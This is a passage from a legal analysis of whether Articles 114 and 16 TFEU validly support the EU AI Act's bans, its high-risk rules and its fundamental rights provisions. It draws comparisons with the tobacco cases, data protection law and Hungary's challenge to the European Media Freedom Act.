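Article 16 may support the ban on emotion recognition if Article 114 does not. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, so banning it also regulates personal data. Recital 3 mentions Article 16 only for police matters, but the preamble cites it for the Act as a whole, and it involves the same legislative procedure as Article 114. In *British American Tobacco*, the Court treated a wrongly added second legal basis as a formal defect that did not invalidate the directive. It might treat a recital that assigns a ban to the wrong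 one of two cited articles the same way.

### Police use and Article 16

Police forces do not compete in a market, and the Court's 2006 ruling on airline passenger data had shown the risk of using Article 114 for public security. The Commission therefore used Article 16 as the legal basis for the ban on live biometric identification. Harta and Kullas, who considered Article 114 right for most of the draft, agreed that it could not support this part. The final Act also relies on Article 16 for its rules on police use of biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction.

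The Council's lawyers also considered Article 87 TFEU, the power over police cooperation, and rejected it in a September 2022 opinion that Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* quotes at length. The lawyers wrote that it was not enough that police might use AI systems, because none of the Act's stated aims concerned public security. The Act followed the logic of product safety law, with market-entry requirements and CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. It did not promote or impede the exchange of police information, and it developed no common investigative techniques.

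The opinion concluded that Article 114 was the only proper basis for the high-risk rules, even where police and courts use the systems. The biometric restrictions also needed Article 16, because their data protection aim was "inextricably linked" to the market aim and not secondary to it. The opinion is not binding, and it is less convincing on the bans than on the high-risk rules because it describes effects on the police as incidental, although the ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement.

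Whether Article 16 can support such a ban is disputed. It covers data processing by member states only when they are "carrying out activities which fall within the scope of Union law". On a broad reading, any link with a field of EU competence is enough, and policing has been such a field since the Lisbon Treaty. Peuker (2023) rejects this reading in *Kompetenzgrenzen der europäischen KI-Regulierung im Bereich der Gefahrenabwehr und Strafverfolgung*, arguing that it would give the EU a say over almost all public administration, contrary to the principle of conferral, because nearly everything an authority does involves personal data.

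Peuker proposes a narrower reading, under which the Treaties must give the EU power over the activity itself and the EU must have used that power. Article 87 TFEU requires cooperation between states, and Article 72 leaves internal security to them. He concludes that the EU cannot ban live identification in purely domestic police work. Supporters of the broad reading warn of chaos if domestic and cross-border data fall under different rules. Peuker answers that EU free-movement law has long allowed that kind of split.

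His article grew out of an opinion for Germany's interior ministry, and it discusses only the 2021 draft's ban on live identification. The same reasoning would also apply to police use of crime prediction and biometric categorisation.

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 is a difficulty for Peuker's view, because it is based on Article 16 and already regulates domestic police data. In January 2023 the Court applied it to the Bulgarian police's collection of fingerprints and DNA from suspects, without questioning the EU's power to regulate this (C-205/21). On Peuker's view, the directive may also exceed the EU's powers, and a directive cannot extend the powers the Treaty grants. But the Court would have to cast doubt on an established law to agree with him.

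The AI Act's use of a prohibition instead of conditions seems a smaller problem. The 2016 directive also contains a prohibition, on profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. And the ban on live identification has exceptions that each state may choose to allow, such as searching for missing people or averting a terrorist attack.

The choice of Article 16 affects Ireland and Denmark, which have special positions on EU policing and criminal justice under protocols to the Treaties. According to *Recital 40* and *Recital 41* of the AI Act, the rules on live identification do not bind Denmark, nor do the rules on police use of crime prediction, biometric categorisation and identification from recorded footage. Ireland is exempt from these rules only where it has stayed outside the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation.

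For crime prediction and biometric categorisation, the exemptions cover use but not sale. On that wording, a company may not sell a prohibited crime prediction system in Denmark, but the ban on use does not bind the Danish police. If the police rules had been based on Article 114, the protocols would not have applied, and both countries would have had to follow the rules in full.

### Could one ban fall alone?

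The Court annulled the tobacco directive's single general prohibition as a whole, but Article 5 of the AI Act defines each banned practice in a separate point. The Court annuls part of a law only if removing that part leaves the substance of the rest unchanged. In 2005 it refused France's request to annul a ban on cosmetics tested on animals, because the ban was inseparable from another part of the same directive (C-244/03).

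The bans in Article 5 look easier to separate. Removing the point on social scoring would not change the meaning of the ban on manipulation. The Court might also divide a single point, for instance by striking out the ban on emotion recognition at work and keeping the ban in schools. The Act is already meant to operate without some of its police rules in Denmark and Ireland, which have exemptions from them.

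The point would most likely arise in a dispute over a fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action. If a court struck down the workplace ban, emotion recognition at work would still have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems from December 2027, because Annex III lists it as high-risk.

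## Can an internal-market law protect fundamental rights?

The argument from posters and ashtrays applies to each of the AI Act's bans separately. A broader objection is that the real aim of the whole Act is to protect fundamental rights, with the market secondary, and that the EU has therefore used its internal-market power for something the Treaties give it no general power to do.

Several provisions of the AI Act show that it is meant to protect fundamental rights. Recital 6 calls it "vital" that AI and the rules on it develop in line with the EU's values and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Annex III lists uses such as exam marking and credit scoring because of the harm they can do to people. To add a use to that list, the Commission must assess the risk to health, safety and fundamental rights under Article 7. The Commission need not show that national laws on that use differ, or that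 anyone sells such systems across borders.

### A common market and a "common regulated market"

In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marusvić contrasts a common market, which needs only the removal of barriers to trade, with a "common regulated market". The latter also restricts what companies may sell and how, for the sake of public interests such as non-discrimination.

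In her account, the AI Act does two things. Its uniform risk classes and conformity assessments (the checks that a high-risk system must pass before sale) let a company sell the same system in every member state. Its duties on data governance and human oversight also reshape the market around values that are not purely economic. Article 114 is a strong basis for the first task, but it becomes a weaker basis as a law gives priority to rights over trade. If protecting rights becomes the Act's core aim rather than an ancillary effect, the Act may rest on the wrong article.

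Marusvić thinks Article 114 has changed in the digital field, where making common rules and building a market have become the same activity. She finds the result desirable, even though it may strain the article's limits, and does not conclude that the Act is invalid. She also takes the addition of Article 16 as a sign that Article 114 alone can't be the legal basis for a regulated market. That inference reads too much into recital 3, which invokes Article 16 only for certain police uses of AI.

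The contrast is also less sharp than it looks. EU product safety law has restricted what companies may sell for decades, and Article 114(3) calls for a high level of protection for health and consumers. Regulating a market is normal under Article 114, but the AI Act is unusual in using it to protect fundamental rights.

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) examine how that interest fits into product safety law. They describe the Act as a hybrid of the product safety and fundamental rights traditions that can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They analyse its design through three themes from writing on law and technology: the pacing problem (technology changes faster than law), the regulatory lens (the kind of law chosen affects which problems regulators notice) and institutional path dependence (institutions tend to keep working as they did before).

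Marusvić cites them for the view that the Act slightly favours safety over fundamental rights, that Article 114 produces regulatory procedures but no new rights obligations, and that the Act is a product safety instrument written in the language of rights. A product safety law fits Article 114 because a law adopted under that article has to work as a market law, and product safety is the kind of market law the EU knows best.

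### Does a rights motive matter?

Germany's "centre of gravity" plea in Tobacco Advertising failed because a health motive does not count against a law that meets the conditions for internal-market legislation. Marusvić nevertheless reads the judgment much as Germany had argued, as closing Article 114 to laws that harmonise the market only incidentally to their real purpose, such as public health. Marusvić also calls paragraphs 95 to 118, where the Court applied its test, an *obiter dictum* (a remark not needed for the decision), but those paragraphs contain the grounds for the annulment.

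Even proof that Parliament passed the AI Act only to protect people's rights would therefore not settle whether its internal-market legal basis is valid. The Court would still ask whether the Act prevents likely obstacles to trade or removes appreciable distortions of competition.

Her reading has better support in an older case. In 1993 the Court held that a directive on waste belonged under the Treaty's environment power, because the internal-market power does not cover a law that harmonises market conditions only incidentally (C-155/91). The Court compares a law's main and secondary aims to choose between two powers, as it did in that case, but there is no general power over fundamental rights that it could choose instead.

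Article 19 TFEU provides a specific legal basis for measures against discrimination, but it requires unanimity in the Council. A critic could therefore argue that the Act's rules against biased training data deprived governments of a veto. The argument seems weak, because Article 19 applies "without prejudice to" the other Treaty provisions, and rules on how companies build a product affect the market more than incidentally.

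The high-risk rules also meet the market conditions more easily than the bans do. They leave the product on sale, and software for sorting job applications or scoring credit can easily cross borders. The evidence of diverging national laws is thin, but Marusvić points to *Inuit*, the case on seal products. The Court held there that a preamble need only describe the general situation, without saying which states' rules cause the problem or how many there are. The vague mention of "certain Member States" in recital 3 may therefore be enough. She sets aside distortion of competition, because recital 3 mentions only that states had explored national rules. The Act's legal basis therefore depends on future obstacles to trade.

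### Health and fundamental rights compared

Germany relied on the Treaty's exclusion of health harmonisation, which remains, with some exceptions, in Article 168 TFEU. No Treaty article contains a general exclusion for fundamental rights. Defenders of the AI Act can therefore argue that if Article 114 supports laws driven by health concerns despite an express exclusion, it must also support laws driven by concern for rights.

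Critics can reply that silence means the opposite under the principle of conferral, since nobody needed to exclude a power that the EU never had. Article 6(1) TEU and Article 51(2) of the Charter both provide that the Charter does not extend the EU's powers. The Council had asked the Court whether the European Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights, and in Opinion 2/94 (1996) the Court found that no Treaty provision gave the institutions "any general power to enact rules on human rights". It also found that the reserve power, now Article 352 TFEU, could not be used to join, because joining would have changed the Community's constitutional system. The Lisbon Treaty later provided for accession, but stated that accession would not affect the EU's powers.

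The Treaties also provide for health in a way they do not for fundamental rights. Article 114(3) explicitly mentions health, and Article 168 makes it part of all EU policies.

The omission of rights from Article 114(3) does not prevent a market law from protecting them, since animal welfare is missing too and the Court still upheld the seal regulation. Opinion 2/94 also partly helps the defenders, because the Court treated respect for human rights as a condition for the lawfulness of Community acts. Article 51(1) of the Charter goes a little further and requires the institutions to promote the application of the Charter within their powers. Together these sources rule out a free-standing EU law on human rights, but not a market law that protects rights while regulating a product.

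The EU has used its internal-market power to protect fundamental rights before, in Directive 95/46, its first general data protection law. Article 1 required states to protect people's fundamental rights, privacy in particular, and forbade them to restrict the flow of personal data between member states on those grounds. In 2003 the Court applied the directive to an Austrian law on disclosing public employees' salaries (C-465/00), although the link with trade was faint. It reasoned that a law based on the internal-market power need not be linked to free movement in every situation it covers, and it repeated this reasoning in the 2006 tobacco judgment.

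That ruling concerned the directive's scope, not its validity. A critic can add that the member states later created separate Treaty powers for data protection and discrimination, but no general power for fundamental rights. Still, the directive was in force for more than two decades, and it is hard to see how the Court could reject an internal-market law for having a rights objective without retrospectively casting doubt on the directive.

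### Where member states may go further

A law under Article 114 must also help products move between member states. The 1998 tobacco directive let states adopt stricter rules and had no free-movement clause, and the Court counted this against it. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no separate article with such a clause either. Its promise of free movement is only in recital 1.

Full harmonisation has much the same effect. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, explains that once the EU has legislated in a field it shares with the member states, they can act there only where EU law leaves room. He finds that the Act fully harmonises providers' duties and leaves states very little scope to add to them. For example, a state could not require providers of recruitment software to prepare an extra technical file.

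The Act makes some express exceptions:

- Under Article 5(5), states may adopt stricter laws on live remote biometric identification.
- Article 26(10) gives them the same freedom over identification from recorded footage.
- Article 2(11) lets them keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

The first two pose little difficulty for the legal basis, because the rules on police use of these systems rest on Article 16. The third poses more, because a vendor of staff-monitoring software could comply with the Act and still find that some states forbid employers to use its product. Defenders of the legal basis can rely on *Philip Morris*, in which the Court allowed the legislature to harmonise some aspects of a product and leave the rest to the states. Here the Act harmonises how companies build and sell the software, while states keep some control over its use at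 work.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the Commission's draft of the Act could block legitimate national policy. The draft covered AI systems in general but placed heavy duties on only a few, so states risked losing the power to regulate systems that the EU itself barely regulated. Minimum harmonisation would have met that concern, but it would also have brought the Act closer to the 1998 directive, because every stricter national rule is a possible barrier to trade. A legislature that relies on Article 114 therefore has a reason to limit how far states can go in protecting rights.

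Gill-Pedro thinks the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 escapes this constraint. The Commission's proposal did not contain it. Parliament wanted to require it of everyone who uses a high-risk system, but the Council resisted. The final duty falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services, plus companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. Before using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it may harm and in what way, and what oversight and safeguards they plan, and then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

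This duty resembles the risk management that Article 9 requires of providers, who must also identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but Gill-Pedro argues that the two duties differ in purpose. The provider's duty is uniform so that systems can circulate, whereas the deployer's is a minimum. A public authority may therefore examine a system more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, carry out an assessment where the Act requires none, or decide not to use the system.

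Gill-Pedro supports this with an analogy from *Keck and Mithouard*, a 1993 case about a French ban on reselling goods at a loss. The Court held that national rules on "selling arrangements", which govern how goods are sold rather than the goods themselves, do not hinder trade if they affect domestic and imported products equally. He treats an authority's decision to assess or reject an AI system in the same way, so a vendor could not challenge it under free-movement law.

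The wording of the Act is a problem for his argument. Where the legislature wanted to let states go further, as with workers, it said so explicitly, and Article 27 contains no such sentence. Recital 1 also counts against national restrictions on the *use* of AI that the Act does not explicitly authorise. His argument is most convincing for an individual authority that decides not to buy an AI system, since nothing in the Act obliges anyone to use AI, and less so for a national law that requires every bank to carry out a wider assessment.

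If Gill-Pedro is right, Article 27 becomes harder to base on Article 114. If differences between assessments do not hinder trade, they are not obstacles that the EU can remove through harmonisation. Defenders would have to argue either that Article 27 is an accessory to the high-risk rules, which do help trade, or that banks and insurers in different states need equal conditions of competition. The first argument seems better, because the Court was willing in 2006 to look at a measure as a whole.

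### Hungary's challenge to the European Media Freedom Act

Hungary's pending case against the European Media Freedom Act (C-486/24) is the closest the Court has come to this question. The Act protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, and sets rules on media ownership and public broadcasters. Hungary asks the Court to annul all of it or, failing that, seven groups of provisions.

*Action brought on 10 July 2024* (2024), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists ten pleas. In the first, Hungary argues that the regulation's real aim is democracy and the rule of law, not the internal market. It adds that the regulation does not govern the economic side of media services, and that it intrudes on national security and on culture, where the Treaty excludes harmonisation. The second plea concerns subsidiarity and proportionality, and the third concerns the vagueness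 of the regulation's concepts. In the other seven, Hungary challenges individual groups of provisions.

During the negotiations, the Council's lawyers found Article 114 a sufficient legal basis, according to a Danish government note, *Notat til Folketingets Europaudvalg om intervention i EU-Domstolens sag C-486/24* (2024). Denmark had doubts at first, and its parliament's Europe committee objected that the EU should not regulate the field. But the government supported the amended text and planned to intervene on the side of Parliament and the Council. No other member state has taken Hungary's position, according to Liberties' *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges*.

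Liberties cannot intervene in the case, so it published its arguments as *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026). It argues that government interference has forced some media companies out of national markets, and that state-supported outlets compete unfairly with those that lack state support. It accepts that media freedom is not in itself a core objective of Article 114, but regards it as ancillary to a working media market.

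These are real market problems, though much of the group's evidence comes from Hungary. Longo, a law professor at the University of Florence, reports a related objection from sceptics, who say the Commission's impact assessment dealt with problems in particular countries, notably Poland and Hungary, and was wrong to call them "fragmentation". Longo defends Article 114 as the only viable route without a Treaty change. That can't be sufficient under the principle of conferral, because the lack of another legal basis does not expand the EU's powers under Article 114.

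Longo places the AI Act in the same family of digital laws, but the two Acts differ in ways that affect what a judgment on one would mean for the other. If Hungary won because of the exclusion for culture, the ruling would have little bearing on the AI Act, since rights have no such exclusion. If it won because the regulation's real aim was democracy, the AI Act's legal basis would be in serious doubt. If Hungary lost on the first plea, the case for the AI Act's legal basis would be considerably stronger, because AI systems are more obviously traded products than editorial independence is.

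The Court may never rule on Article 114 in the media case, because Hungary could withdraw it. A new Hungarian government under Péter Magyar took office in May 2026 and has been trying to settle other disputes with the EU. In June Magyar said he would ask the European Parliament to drop a lawsuit over the release of EU funds to Hungary, according to Reuters' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release* (2026). In November the EU courts closed two Hungarian cases about military aid to Ukraine at Hungary's request, according to *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Cole reported no ruling in the media case in May, and there is no public report of a ruling or a withdrawal, so the case appears to be still pending in early December 2026.

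### A valid basis that weakens protection

Some critics object more to Article 114's effect on the AI Act's content than to the EU's use of it. Marusvić fears that a law that treats AI systems as products will keep rights secondary to economic objectives. She points to systems below the high-risk threshold, which face few duties but can still affect privacy, free expression or equal treatment. Longo reports a similar worry that the Media Freedom Act, as a market law, turns freedom of expression into a commodity.

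Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This definition suits a faulty brake better than a small bias repeated across thousands of job applications. Companies also make many of the judgments about risk themselves. As Gill-Pedro notes, a provider can take a system listed in Annex III out of the high-risk regime by documenting its own assessment that the system poses no significant risk.

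These critics want the EU to protect rights more, so a successful challenge to the legal basis would not help them. Member states would regain the freedom to legislate, but people in states that did not use it would lose the protection the Act gives them.

Article 114 is also probably not the reason the AI Act lacks stronger individual rights. The 1995 data protection directive rested on the same power, and it gave people rights to see their data, to object to its use and, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act itself provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Parliament and the Council chose the product safety model, and they could probably add stronger individual rights to the Act without a new legal basis, as long as the common rules still helped AI systems to move between member states.
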